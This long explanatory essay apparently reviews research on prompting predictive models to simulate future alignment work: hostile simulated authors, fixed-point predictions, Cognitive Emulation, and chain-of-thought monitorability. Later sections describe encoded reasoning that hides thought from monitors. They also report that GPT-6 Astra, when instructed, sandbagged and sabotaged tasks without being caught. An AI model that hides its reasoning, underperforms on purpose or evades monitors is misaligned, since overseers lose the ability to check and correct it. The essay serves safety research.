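A predictor given a future date might predict a document written in the present that claims to come from the future. Its training data include no real documents from 2050, but plenty of fiction set in the future. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the models of their time mostly did this. They noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present, even when told to write from a later date.

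In informal tests in January 2023, they also gave a version of GPT-3.5 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. The model often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date. But it was erratic, and might reject an article dated 2050 and then accept it when the date was changed to 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting a report of snow in New York in July and one about midterm elections in a year without any.

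If a model treats the future as fiction, the prompt "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" may produce an April Fools' joke. Users could add evidence against this, such as detailed reviews, cryptographically signed endorsements, or proof that the textbook was still online on other days of the year. Developers could also label all training text with its date and web address, so that users can specify a source through the labels instead of just naming it in the text. But the labels are also only observations, and a model might assign some probability to a label being wrong. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers commit to never training on false labels, even if users later put false ones in prompts.

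Another option is to train on documents in the order people wrote them, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. This would teach it to look ahead, but perhaps only by the short intervals between one batch of documents and the next.

A model might also recognize the whole collection of documents as a prompt and predict how a user would make it longer. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can prevent this by forging the documents better, because some features of the world are much easier to check than to fake. Their example is the factors of a very large number that nobody has factored, a harder version of 3127. They would rather have a model that recognizes a prompt and still answers as if the documents were real. They expect commercial developers to work on this anyway, since a model that only extends its prompts is of little use.

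### What a stronger predictor infers

A predictor that does treat a date or a report as real will infer what led to it. If someone will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues imagine prompting a model with the news that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model might infer that he wanted to be near his family. If its training data showed that he grew up in the Bay Area, it would need another explanation, and might infer an earthquake, because earthquakes are hard to predict even for a very advanced model.

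The same prompt leads the better-informed model to predict a different world, so a user who has tested a prompt on a weak model can't assume that a stronger one will interpret it the same way.

A model can infer who wrote a text, partly from its quality. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, as AI systems improve, if the heading in a prompt describes an exceptionally good research paper, that quality may become evidence that an AI wrote the paper rather than the target researcher.

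Hubinger and colleagues found a hint of this in a version of GPT-3.5. Under the heading "The future of AI", it produced a bland essay that ended, "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author directly below the heading, with no essay text, it produced "Sophia". The essay's prose may have led the model to predict an AI author. But a line about the author may also be more common at the end of articles by AI systems, and this model's fine-tuning may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The more recent tests of evaluation awareness by Heidari and colleagues did not cover who wrote a document.

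### The probability of an AI author

Bayes' rule shows how quickly quality can change the likely author. In terms of odds, it is

O(AI | quality) = O(AI) × P(quality | AI) / P(quality | human)

Suppose that 5% of the papers that would otherwise fit the heading have an AI author, and that an AI's paper is 20 times as likely as a human's to have the requested quality. Multiplying the initial odds of 5 to 95 by 20 gives 100 to 95, or about a 51% probability that the author is an AI. If only 0.5% of the papers have an AI author, the initial odds are 0.5 to 99.5, and multiplying by 20 gives 10 to 99.5, or about 9%.

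These numbers are assumptions, but they show that a prompt can become unsafe either because AI systems write a larger share of papers or because the user asks for something that humans are less likely to produce. If the probability starts at 0.5%, asking for work that an AI is 200 times as likely as a human to produce again brings it to about 50%.

In 2026, an AI could plausibly be the author of a research paper. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The company says the system had a complete proof by the third day. In alignment research, the agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner built already propose and test methods. For some kinds of paper, it is reasonable for a predictor trained on recent text to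 start with a probability of AI authorship nearer 5% than 0.5%, and to assign a higher one for later years.

Most of these AI authors are probably ordinary systems doing what people asked, so a high probability of AI authorship does not imply a high probability of sabotage. AI authorship still undermines the case for simulation, because about half of the samples in the first example would not imitate the target researcher at all. Adding a statement that the researcher worked without AI would help only a little, since an AI author could write that too.

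### Predicting a hostile author

Hubinger and colleagues are most worried about prompts that lead a model to predict a powerful AI with harmful aims. Suppose the prompt presents a full solution to the alignment problem, dated a year from now. Human researchers might have found the solution, or a deceptive AI might have published something that looks like one in order to influence whoever asks a predictor for it. Both a deceptive AI doing this and humans fully solving alignment within a year seem far-fetched, so the prediction depends on which is more likely.

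The training data doesn't need to contain any writing by such an AI. The model only has to infer that one could exist and what it might want. The model also doesn't have to be superintelligent. If a human researcher did her best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write, her colleagues would be unwise to follow her advice, even though her abilities were only human.

Asking for research from a future becomes more dangerous as hostile AI becomes more likely in that future, but people also need the research more. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the method does nothing to reduce the overall risk unless users can choose conditions that break this link.

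*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* quantifies the danger under the pessimistic assumption that a manipulative AI, if one already exists in the predicted world, can guess which condition the user will choose and arrange events to satisfy it. The condition then has a probability of about 1 in worlds with such an AI and a smaller probability *c* in worlds without one, so conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by about 1/*c*.

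If the model initially assigns odds of 1 to 10,000 to a hidden AI, a condition with a probability of one in a thousand raises them to 1 to 10, and a one-in-a-million condition raises them to 100 to 1. These initial odds therefore limit how unlikely a condition can safely be. The length of the prediction adds a separate risk, because a world that begins without a dangerous AI might build one. For example, it could be safe to request ten more years of research but not a thousand.

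The post also works out when a simulation would be better than trying the same plan in reality. Let *n* be the probability the model gives to a world without a manipulative AI before the user adds any condition, and let *c* be the plan's chance of success in such a world. After conditioning on success, the probability that the simulated world has no manipulative AI is

*nc* / (*nc* + 1 − *n*)

With *n* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, this is about 47%, compared with a 10% chance if people carry out the plan themselves. With *n* = 0.4, it is about 6%, so they should not simulate. Simulation is better when *n* is greater than 1/(2 − *c*), which is always more than one half. The comparison assumes that people can successfully use a solution from a safe simulation, and that a manipulated solution is always fatal. It also requires an estimate of *n*, and the post leaves open whether anyone could measure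 *n* safely.

### Wentworth's limits

Wentworth finds a similar limit by considering how a model generalizes. To write his post from 2050, a model has to go well beyond the writing it learned from. If it cannot, it will produce only familiar ideas. But if it generalizes too well and predicts that AI will take over before 2050, it will produce what a vastly superhuman AI would write while pretending to be him. Nobody knows how wide the range between these failures is, or whether it includes anything useful. He considers nearby dates much safer than distant ones.

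He measures the difficulty in bits of optimization, meaning how far someone must narrow down the possible futures to reach a good one:

bits = −log₂ P(good future)

If a model predicts a 1-in-32 chance that humanity survives advanced AI on its current path, selecting a future in which humanity survives takes 5 bits. He argues that imitating humans can supply only a limited number of bits, so it helps most when people are already fairly close to success.

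At 20 bits, the chance of avoiding a takeover is about one in a million, and the worlds that avoid one are likely to be strange. Perhaps a nuclear war or an asteroid ended AI development, or aliens intervened. Wentworth also mentions time travel. When avoiding a takeover is this improbable, such events may be more likely explanations than researchers working undisturbed until they succeed. This problem would remain even if developers could alter the network's internals to request a world without a takeover, because the model would still fill in the most probable reason for it. They would have to specify the world they wanted in much more detail.

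Under the pessimistic assumption about a hidden AI, the 5-bit condition multiplies the odds that there is such an AI by 32, and the 20-bit condition multiplies them by about a million. Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on that assumption, because a world that has survived an asteroid may contain no alignment research.

### Unlikely worlds that are easy to imagine

One reader of Wentworth's post objected that a condition can be very unlikely without being difficult for the model to handle. A prompt might list the weather for 20 days, with rain on 14 August, sun on the 15th, rain again on the 16th and so on. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, any particular list has a probability of about one in a million. But each day in it is ordinary, so the model does not have to predict anything unlike its training data.

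The reader suggested that, because weather affects turnout, a user could specify ordinary weather that happens to keep certain voters at home in important districts. The winning politicians might then regulate AI strictly, which would lower the chance of a hostile AI in the predicted world. The reader acknowledged that the convenient pattern might lead the model to predict that an AI had engineered the weather. The condition is useful only if it lowers the probability of a hostile AI faster than it lowers the probability of the whole world.

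In a discussion under *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a reader pointed out that a hidden AI might not be able to guess which condition the user would choose. If it guesses correctly with probability *p*, and the condition would be observed with probability *c* without a hidden AI, then observing the condition multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by *p*/*c*, which could be less than 1. If a thousand weather patterns would all lead to strict regulation, the user could make *p* very small by picking one at random.

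The reply was that picking a pattern at random gains nothing over asking for any of the useful patterns. Suppose there are four mutually exclusive patterns, each with a probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, a hidden AI can match it a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as chance, so the odds of a hidden AI double. If the user asks for any of the four, a hidden AI can always produce one, but one happens by chance half the time, so the odds also double. The reader accepted this argument, although the person who made it wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning randomization.

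The weather objection is therefore right about the detail in a condition, but Wentworth's limit still applies. A long list of rainy days adds little suspicion if almost any other list would have served as well. If only one pattern in a thousand produces the right government, the user still needs about 10 bits, however ordinary each day looks. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* recommends the broadest condition that serves the purpose. It also points out that a simulated world only has to write a solution down. A world whose researchers publish the answer but have no chance to use it would still give the user what they need.

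### Choosing a safer world

Users could try to condition the model on a world that is unlikely to contain powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditions such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a severe solar flare or a long loss of interest in AI. They also consider a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working. The model only has to assign these events a reasonable probability. But a condition about the future cannot remove an AI that already exists and can fake the evidence. The user may also misjudge the probability the model assigns to an event. For example, the model might have enough information about international politics to give the war almost no chance.

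If a model were trained only on older data, its predictions would start from a time when a hidden AI was less plausible. But the model would lack everything written since then, and developers could request only research that might have appeared between the last training document and the present. They could instead keep the newer data and ask about an altered past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, but that data would show that no such war took place. The model might then treat the prompt as fiction or as evidence that something had falsified the record.

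If excluding AI is too hard, it might be enough to make the predicted AI trustworthy. Developers could write a prompt in which all the leading laboratories have adopted the safest known way of building AI. Hubinger and colleagues object that the developers would need to know which way is safest, and could then use it themselves. Still, the simulated world might have better coordination and more careful testing than the real one. Hubinger and colleagues consider specifying trustworthy AI more useful as a precaution, in case an attempt to exclude AI fails.

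The user could also start by asking for research on a smaller question, such as how to condition predictors safely. Human researchers are more likely to make progress on this than to solve the whole alignment problem, so the answer is more likely to come from a human. But the user still has to trust that answer. The simulated researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists, and by then the developers would have used up their lead over competitors by building the predictor.

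### Checking, dividing and filtering the work

Other remedies change the output or the data instead of the choice of world. Developers could accept that the predicted author might be a hostile AI and allow only proofs that a computer can check. The quantum computing result that Clark reports was reportedly checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the approach works for some important questions. Hubinger and colleagues object that people do not know how to verify most of what they want from a powerful AI this way, and that a verifier may have flaws, especially if people also read the output. Even with a verified theorem, developers would not know whether it was the right one to rely on.

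Dividing a project into many short pieces would shorten the period each prediction covers. The arithmetic in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* supports dividing a project when the whole is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose *n* is 0.9 and a plan has two independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success. Simulating both steps at once gives about an 8% chance of a safe result, compared with about 22% for simulating them separately, if the risks in the two runs are also independent.

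More runs also increase the chance of getting a hostile author. If each run independently has a 1% chance of a hostile author, the chance that at least one of a hundred does is about 63%. Hubinger and colleagues note that the runs may not be independent from the user's point of view. The model may already assign a probability near 0 or 1 to hostile AI existing, in which case either all the runs are safe or none are, and running more adds little risk. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* adds that a hidden AI could keep that probability away from both extremes by leaving no trace on the internet.

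Removing AI-generated text from the training data might teach a model that its data never come from an AI, even when they describe a world full of AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the data no longer support that lesson if any AI text gets through, and that developers do not know how to control which lesson a model learns. They add that a hostile AI could get around the restriction by persuading people to write what it wants. Filtering has become harder now that AI systems contribute to research, because a paper under a human name may contain an AI's ideas, proofs or prose.

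Developers could instead remove the documents that make hostile AI seem likely. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* warns that this would also make the model less capable. The remaining remedy in the 2023 paper is to ask for less ability, which limits how much a simulated researcher can contribute.

### The repeated day

Another reader of Wentworth's post suggested a way to get more research without simulating further into the future. The model simulates the researcher for a short time, such as a day, and saves her notes. It then simulates her waking up on the same date, with no memory of the previous simulated day but with all the notes from it. After a thousand rounds she has done a thousand days of work, but the simulated world is never more than a day past the starting date. The starting date can move forward as time passes in the real world.

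The reader acknowledged that a hostile AI might take over during the simulated day, but thought this was a milder problem. The model may know enough about the present to be confident that no takeover will happen on that date. The real researcher is also available, so the system can occasionally ask her to check a prediction. For simulations that do run into the future, someone had earlier suggested on a forum giving the researcher a button to press if a hostile AI attacks, but the button would not help in a surprise takeover.

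If, for illustration, the model expects a 5% chance of a takeover each year, the chance is about 40% within ten years and about 0.014% on any one day. Over 3,650 repeated days, the chance of at least one takeover is again about 40% if every day carries the same independent risk. The scheme is safer because it can use a date on which the risk is unusually low, and because a model that is sure about that date will give the same answer every time.

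The notes create another problem, because real researchers don't receive a thousand days of their own research overnight. Hubinger and colleagues raise this objection to feeding the results of one simulation into the next, since a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. A predictor may infer that an AI wrote the notes. Even if it correctly infers that the AI was a predictor like itself, it might not predict that the AI was safe. Developers would need some way other than a prompt to establish the repeated day as a genuine counterfactual.

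The researcher would also have to relearn her work every morning. Byrnes argued that some understanding takes months of changes in a person's brain, and notes may not restore it within a day. The scheme better suits research that she can divide into short tasks and explain fully in writing.

### Predictions that change what they predict

People who read a simulated paper may act on it, which would change the future it was supposed to predict. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a powerful language model would have shaped most of the future it predicts. For example, a researcher who writes a paper in 2050 might have spent years reading simulated papers.

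Suppose a predictor can produce a paper that recommends method A or one that recommends method B. If nobody reads the prediction, the researcher has a 30% chance of choosing A and a 50% chance of choosing B. Reading the paper on A would convince her and raise her chance of choosing A to 90%, while reading the paper on B would raise her chance of choosing B to only 60%. A predictor that ignores its own influence will favour B, but one that accounts for its influence and maximises accuracy will produce the paper on A, because that prediction is more likely to come true once she reads it.

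Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a model that predicts a fall in a share price, which leads investors to sell and the price to fall. Each investor may do best to sell even though they would all prefer the price to rise, so people will not necessarily avoid a future just because it looks bad. A prediction that remains correct after people have reacted to it is a *fixed point*. Many futures may be fixed points, and choosing among them for accuracy favours the easiest to predict, which need not be the best. The paper notes, for example, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

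The commenter was more hopeful, reasoning that if reading the model's output doubles the chance of success, the only fixed point is success. But a future with no chance of success is also a fixed point, because doubling zero gives zero.

Training on fixed text does not reward a model for influencing events, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it does not teach the model to ignore its influence either. No past document shows what should happen when the model's own prediction could affect the answer. The data include writing by people who consider how others will respond to their forecasts, and a model could learn to reason the same way.

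One proposal is to ask about a world in which nobody reads the prediction. Conditioning on this directly would be suspicious, because people rarely build a powerful predictor and then ignore it. Users could instead commit to letting a random number decide whether they read the output, then condition on the number that means they do not. An AI cannot manipulate a truly random number, but the model may assign some probability to tampering with the generator. Other predictors in that world might also forecast what this one would have written and pass the forecast to people who act on it.

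If a model predicted the past, its output could not cause the events it describes. However, a model that knows it exists might take its own creation as given, predict a past that leads to it, and so end up predicting itself. Hubinger and colleagues would ideally like a model that never considers the effects of its predictions. But a prediction can influence the people who read it, the questions they ask next, and other AI systems that anticipate it, and the paper does not offer a reliable way to train a model to disregard all such effects.

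It concludes that users probably need to condition on a world with no powerful AI of any kind. This is stricter than excluding hostile AI, because even a harmless predictor can reflect another one's predictions. The stricter condition is also harder to reconcile with a prompt for research from 2050. AI systems already write some research in 2026, so a world without powerful AI in 2050 needs an explanation for why development stopped, and the model will supply one if the user does not.

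## Keeping the simulated research within human-level reasoning

Developers can restrict the simulation to what capable humans could do, instead of choosing a safer world for the model to predict. They can limit the ability shown in the finished paper, the reasoning the model writes down while producing it, or the computation the network performs in a single forward pass.

Limiting one of these does not limit the others. Carlson's chess predictor produced human-level output, giving probabilities for the moves people would play, mistakes included, but it consulted an engine stronger than any human. A network too weak to do anything difficult in one pass can still produce superhuman work if it writes for long enough. A model can also write notes that anyone could follow while doing a calculation the notes don't describe.

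### Asking for no more than people could do

Hubinger and colleagues set the ceiling for safe requests at "max human", the most that any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. If a user asks for something that no conceivable group of people could do, a good predictor will almost certainly predict that an AI wrote it.

They add that users should never ask for more than the model can deliver. In the earlier example with few AI authors, asking for a more demanding paper raised the chance of an AI author from 9% to about 50%. If the model can only write the easier paper, the more demanding prompt produces no better work and carries more than five times the risk. Users could find the model's limit by trying increasingly demanding prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve. But they would have to exceed the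 limit at least once to notice it, and would need a way to measure quality, which is hard for conceptual research.

With reasoning kept at or below human level, the benefit comes from speed, numbers and long uninterrupted work. A simulated team running a hundred times as fast as people would do five years of thinking in about 18 days, but a month-long experiment would still take a month. The team would have to deliver its work in stages, because five years of research arriving at once would itself suggest an AI author. Byrnes's objection also applies, since a frozen network may not learn over five simulated years as real researchers would.

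Hubinger and colleagues accept that this approach stops working once models reach some level of ability. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will be useful below that level, and that people can use them to align the next generation. Below that level, they also expect careful prompting to compete with other ways of using the same model. They reason that most of a model's ability comes from predicting text, and that a model that predicts people can produce plans by predicting people who plan.

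They wrote this in early 2023. A few months later, according to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI first became confident that it could scale up the training of models to reason. Much of a model's ability may now come from training that rewards results, and a laboratory that asks a model only for what people would write may lose some of that ability. The research agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested, for example, could keep any method that scored well.

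In the 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues also consider whether an agent would outperform a predictor by managing its own time and attention better. They argue that a predictor can plan this too, and that any competent one probably has to. They acknowledge that this makes the predictor a mesa-optimizer in some capacity. Their ceiling on capability therefore applies to the simulated people, but the internal optimizer that decides how to simulate them may be far more capable.

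### Cognitive Emulation

In 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture proposed Cognitive Emulation, which would restrict how a system reasons as well as how much it can do. A chess program built this way would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". An engine that searches millions of positions and then picks a mediocre move would not qualify, even if its play looked human.

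Conjecture proposes emulating human thought processes rather than brains. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it does what a human mind would do and nothing else happens unnoticed. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone understanding why "Magic". Some Magic is unavoidable, since nobody fully understands human intuition either, but designers would use as little as possible and record where it is. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which makes programmers label any code that gives up the language's usual memory protections. Designers who understood each part could then put bounds on the whole system and tell if it was about to go outside the range of human reasoning.

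People would trust a mind upload because of how it was made, even though its contents would remain a black box. Conjecture wants a system that people can trust because they understand what is inside. Conjecture's test of success is whether the emulations could replace the people in any scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. That test is weaker than the aim, because an accurate imitator could pass it whatever its reasons.

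The announcement does not describe a working design. One critic suggested that a planning component could have no training in programming, so it would have to request software from a separate component by writing a specification in English. People could read the specification and check the software against it. Similarly, a simulated researcher might have one part that proposes explanations for a result and another that designs experiments to distinguish between those explanations, with the two parts communicating only through readable notes.

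Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, which made the proposal hard for critics to evaluate. Three readers who studied it together asked what the building blocks were and what past work showed that understandable parts could make a powerful system. They also doubted that understanding a system's present abilities would reveal the limits of its future ones. They pointed out that someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could not necessarily predict what the child would be able to do at thirty.

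The readers also asked whether the approach could compete without a worldwide agreement to avoid Magic. Conjecture accepts that its path is slower, and gives the example of Deep Blue, the 1990s chess computer. Deep Blue needed a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which was in some sense simpler.

The human-level bound may also be easy to remove. Connor Leahy, who led Conjecture, said in an interview that he expected anyone could make such a system superhuman by changing some variables, and that it would then no longer be safe. He was aiming for a system that does not kill everyone when a responsible user follows the instructions. Such a system is worth having, but it relies on the user to keep the limit in place. The proposal also gives no way to prove that a component performs the human step and nothing more. If the component is a large neural network,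 that proof would have to cover what happens inside a forward pass.

### Long chains of weak steps

*Sequential reasoning* splits a task into many written steps, so that each forward pass has to do only a little computation. For example, a student can look for the factors of 3127 by writing out one trial division after another, using only simple arithmetic at each step. A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes in this way before its answer.

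Hubinger and colleagues explain that writing out steps helps a predictor in two ways. It divides a hard prediction into easier ones, which gives the model more computation. It also makes the text more likely to have come from a good reasoner than a poor one. Once AI systems reason better than people, this second effect brings back the problem that the predictor may simulate an AI author.

Transformers need written steps for hard problems because each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. The network can use results it stored while processing earlier tokens, but only in layers above those that produced them. In a network with 100 layers, a calculation in which every step depends on the one before can therefore run for at most 100 layers before it has to continue through a written token, which starts again at the bottom of the stack. Over 10,000 tokens, the network can do up to a million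 layers of dependent computation this way. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, considers the need for written steps fortunate because it forces models to put their reasoning on difficult tasks into language that people can read.

However, the token that carries the calculation forward need not make sense to a reader. A choice among 50,000 tokens can carry nearly 16 bits of information, and a network could in principle pass on a result by choosing "so" over "therefore". Schulz (2025) calls this threat "encoded reasoning", which includes deliberately hidden messages, language that gradually drifts from ordinary usage, and reasoning too alien for people to follow. He distinguishes it from "neuralese", in which the model reasons in internal numbers without writing any words.

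Hubinger and colleagues propose weak forward passes as a protection against the internal searches over programs described earlier. A model could do powerful work over a long chain before any single pass could run such a search. As models improve, single passes will grow stronger too, so the protection lasts only if the chain becomes able to oversee them in time. Let *S* be the level of model ability at which a single pass can first search over algorithms, and let *O* be the level at which the whole chain can first oversee such a search. Oversight should work if

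*O* < *S*

If the order is reversed, models with an ability between *S* and *O* could run searches that neither they nor their users can check. Simulated researchers could help develop the oversight if the chain becomes good enough to do useful alignment research before *S*. If that happens only after *S*, the danger arrives before they can help.

One reason to expect the safe order is that a chain of thousands of passes can do much more than one pass, so models should be able to do a given task with written steps some time before they can do it without them. A participant in a forum discussion of chains of thought argued on these grounds that the first models able to do dangerous things would have to write down their reasoning. But overseeing a search is a different task from running one, because the overseer has to find the search in the network's internal activity, which requires inspection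 tools as well as reasoning skill. A chain could therefore be far better than a single pass at research and still be unable to check what the pass is doing.

Ordinary training also makes single passes stronger, because it rewards a network for guessing results that people needed many steps to reach.

Requiring the steps to be human ones may keep a model from dividing up a problem in the way that best suits its own strengths and weaknesses, which differ from a person's. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting a person whose strengths resemble the model's, or asking the predicted person to divide the problem in a way that suits an AI. They acknowledge that the first makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, and that the second implies a world with AI systems in it.

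### What models can do without written steps

*Think Fast* (2026) estimates how well leading models perform when they have to answer without writing any reasoning. It expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 seconds to an hour.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on the same set of tasks. The model had to give its final answer immediately, and on 31 of the 37 benchmarks that answer was a single token. Some of the percentages of correct answers are below.

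| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Abstract patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

These gains are large, although Astra received a different instruction from the earlier models, one that helped stop it from reasoning first. Its time horizon is much less certain. The estimate from the 31 single-token benchmarks was 2.5 hours, but this is unreliable because Astra got nearly everything right on many of them. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Their best guess is between 15 and 40 minutes. The individual benchmarks with usable results gave horizons from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's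 overall figure.

The median forecast in *Think Fast* was that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. If the best guess is right, progress has been much faster than that.

A smaller experiment with Astra shows that tokens can support computation that isn't written in them. The researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but adding them raised the model's accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Presumably the network used the extra positions for calculations that don't appear in the text. On most of the other tasks, the model's performance improved little or not at all, and on one it got worse.

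None of this shows that a single pass can search over algorithms. A person might need 20 minutes for a problem that a network answers by recognising a pattern, and Astra still fails most sudoku puzzles. One commenter on the Astra estimate worried that even four minutes of unwritten planning would let a person consider how to look for an escape route while appearing harmless. Another replied that up to an hour should not be enough to make real long-term plans or evade good monitors if AI companies are moderately competent, but found the trend extremely concerning.

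Developers can also change how much computation a pass does. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send text through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. If the 100-layer network in the earlier example looped through all its layers four times, it could do 400 layers of dependent computation between one token and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

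### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

Written steps help a reader only if they describe the reasoning that led to the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues that reading chains of thought is a promising way to catch an intention to misbehave, but will miss some cases. Schulz turns this into a two-part safety argument in which developers would show that the model lacks dangerous abilities without its chain of thought, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous ability the chain provides. The first part is close to the requirement for weak passes, and Astra's results suggest that it is becoming harder to meet.

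The steps in a chain of reasoning do not have to be correct to be useful. To improve a model's arithmetic, researchers automatically generated worked examples and put them in prompts. One example included the mistake that a car must go six times as fast to cover the same distance in half the time. A prompt containing this kind of mistake still worked better than some prompts written by people. The examples may have helped by showing the form of an answer, in which case the model's own steps could still have been sensible. A participant in the forum discussion said he had never seen a model write an absurd chain that was useful to it.

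OpenAI has become less confident about monitoring its models' reasoning over the past year. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone, but warned that this might not last. In March 2026, OpenAI still found reasoning generally easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked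 alien intelligence"*, reports that monitorability fell at most output lengths.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to hide what it was doing. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent text, and infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument from the number of layers, since long calculations still have to go through written tokens. But as models become able to do more in a single pass, more tasks need little written reasoning.

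Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, they have become much more capable even when they write out no reasoning. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything there. Even if this works, Pachocki notes, the chain of thought may not reveal tendencies that don't depend on it. He hopes to combine reading the chain of thought with directly monitoring the network's internal activity.

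The decline seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Using a weaker model for longer can keep more of the work in writing. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a laboratory that limits what its model can do in each forward pass may spend more money and time.

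All these models had training beyond prediction, so their written steps play a different role from those of a pure imitator. A pure imitator writes what it predicts the target researcher would have written. She leaves out much of her thinking, so a faithful imitation leaves out the same things. If she would have written that she tried 37 before 53, the imitator will write that too, even if the network had both factors of 3127 before it began writing. The notes can therefore match hers perfectly without showing how the network found the answer.

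### One research task under all three limits

Suppose a laboratory plans to use a new test to detect deceptive models and asks a simulated researcher whether a deceptive model could pass it. The test has a loophole that the real researcher would find in about two weeks.

The user tries to limit the output by asking for a memo like the one the researcher would write after those two weeks. The memo describes the loophole in her style and at her level, but the network's reasoning may exceed that level. It may have found the loophole before writing the first word, along with five others she would have missed. A faithful imitator leaves out those five because she would not have known about them. A deceptive optimizer could also leave out the one she would have found, and the omission would look like an ordinary oversight.

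The developers then limit the written reasoning by dividing the task among several components. One lists the assumptions behind the test, another proposes ways to violate them, and a third checks each proposal against the test's code. People can follow every note the components exchange. However, the component that proposes five violations may have considered thousands and selected those five for a reason that appears in none of the notes. The real researcher could do the same step for comparison, but even an honest copy's list would differ somewhat from hers, so a small difference would prove little.

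The developers limit the forward pass by switching to a smaller network without loops. They can check the limit by prompting the network for the loophole without any notes. If it produces the answer immediately, it did not need the notes, and its forward passes are too strong for the notes to be a reliable record of its reasoning. If it fails, the developers can alter an assumption in the notes and see whether the conclusion changes as it should. If the conclusion stays the same, it probably did not come from the reasoning in the notes. The check without notes assumes that the network is performing at its full ability, and Astra was able to underperform undetected when instructed to.

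Even a network that genuinely passes both checks stores the results of its training in its weights. That training used far more computation than any person's education, so a weak pass may recall a loophole it could never have worked out. Many weak passes can also add up to a search that no human could carry out. A thousand copies working at a hundred times human speed would produce about 270 years' worth of one researcher's notes every day. The search would be in writing, but people could read only a tiny part of it and would have to leave the rest to other models.
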